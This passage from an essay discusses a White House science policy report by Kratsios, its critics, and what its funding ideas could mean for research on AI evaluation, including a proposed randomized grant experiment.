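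The report's recommendations are less decisive than its philosophy. Kratsios wants more agencies on the DARPA model, but also long-term grants for individual scientists, institutes where researchers can follow their curiosity for many years, and "golden tickets" that let one reviewer back a proposal the others dislike. An evaluation funder could therefore cite the report in support of a directed programme, a use-inspired grant or a separate theory institute. Rejecting the linear model removes one argument for funding theory first, but it doesn't determine how much theory to fund.

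Kratsios notes that American companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend together, and concludes that the government should change what it contributes. By Nelson's argument, federal money for evaluation would do the most good in measurement science, where company money is scarcest. In *A New Endless Frontier*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), a policy group, argues that NIST should become the country's hub for AI measurement and standards, which would make it an obvious place to direct that money.

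The report also recommends that science agencies set up units to run controlled experiments on how they make grants. Such a unit could test the crowding-out claim directly. It could, for example, take 80 evaluation projects that reviewers judged fundable and give 40 of them, chosen at random, the usual terms. The other 40 would get the same money on condition that staff spent two days a week studying why the tests work or fail. Suppose outsiders later used a finding from four projects in the first group and 12 in the second. That gap would be a little over two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the condition helped. Because the terms were assigned at random, the gap could not come from better teams choosing better terms.

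Several critics dispute the report's history. According to CSPO's *Science*, an essay from a science policy centre at Arizona State University, American policy kept Bohr and "added Pasteur and Edison" rather than staying with Bush's model for 80 years. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, disputes Kratsios's description of current policy as basic research at universities for companies to commercialise, and considers the evidence that science is slowing down relatively weak. Edgerton suspects that the linear model survives because it makes new policies look new, and that seems to apply here.

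It is unclear whether the new account will change any budgets. *A better mythology for science?* welcomes the report's vision but says it will matter only if practice reflects it. In *OSTP Report Outlines New Vision for the U.S. Research Enterprise*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers expects agencies to base new guidance on the report, although some of its funding models may need legislation. The White House attached its research budget priorities for fiscal year 2028 to the report, and these have drawn some of the strongest criticism.

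*美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science* magazine, reports that Democrats in Congress complained that the priorities would narrow the range of subjects the government supports, move money into commercial fields such as AI, quantum computing and fusion, and squeeze traditional basic research. The astrophysicist Keivan Stassun compared the plan to cutting down apple trees and expecting more apple pie.

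Funding priorities could increase spending on AI evaluation while cutting research it depends on. AI testers take much of their method from statistics and probability, but grants for those subjects do not count as AI spending. An agency could move $10 million from those grants to AI testing and report an increase in support for evaluation, and for some years nobody could show from the test results that anything was missing.
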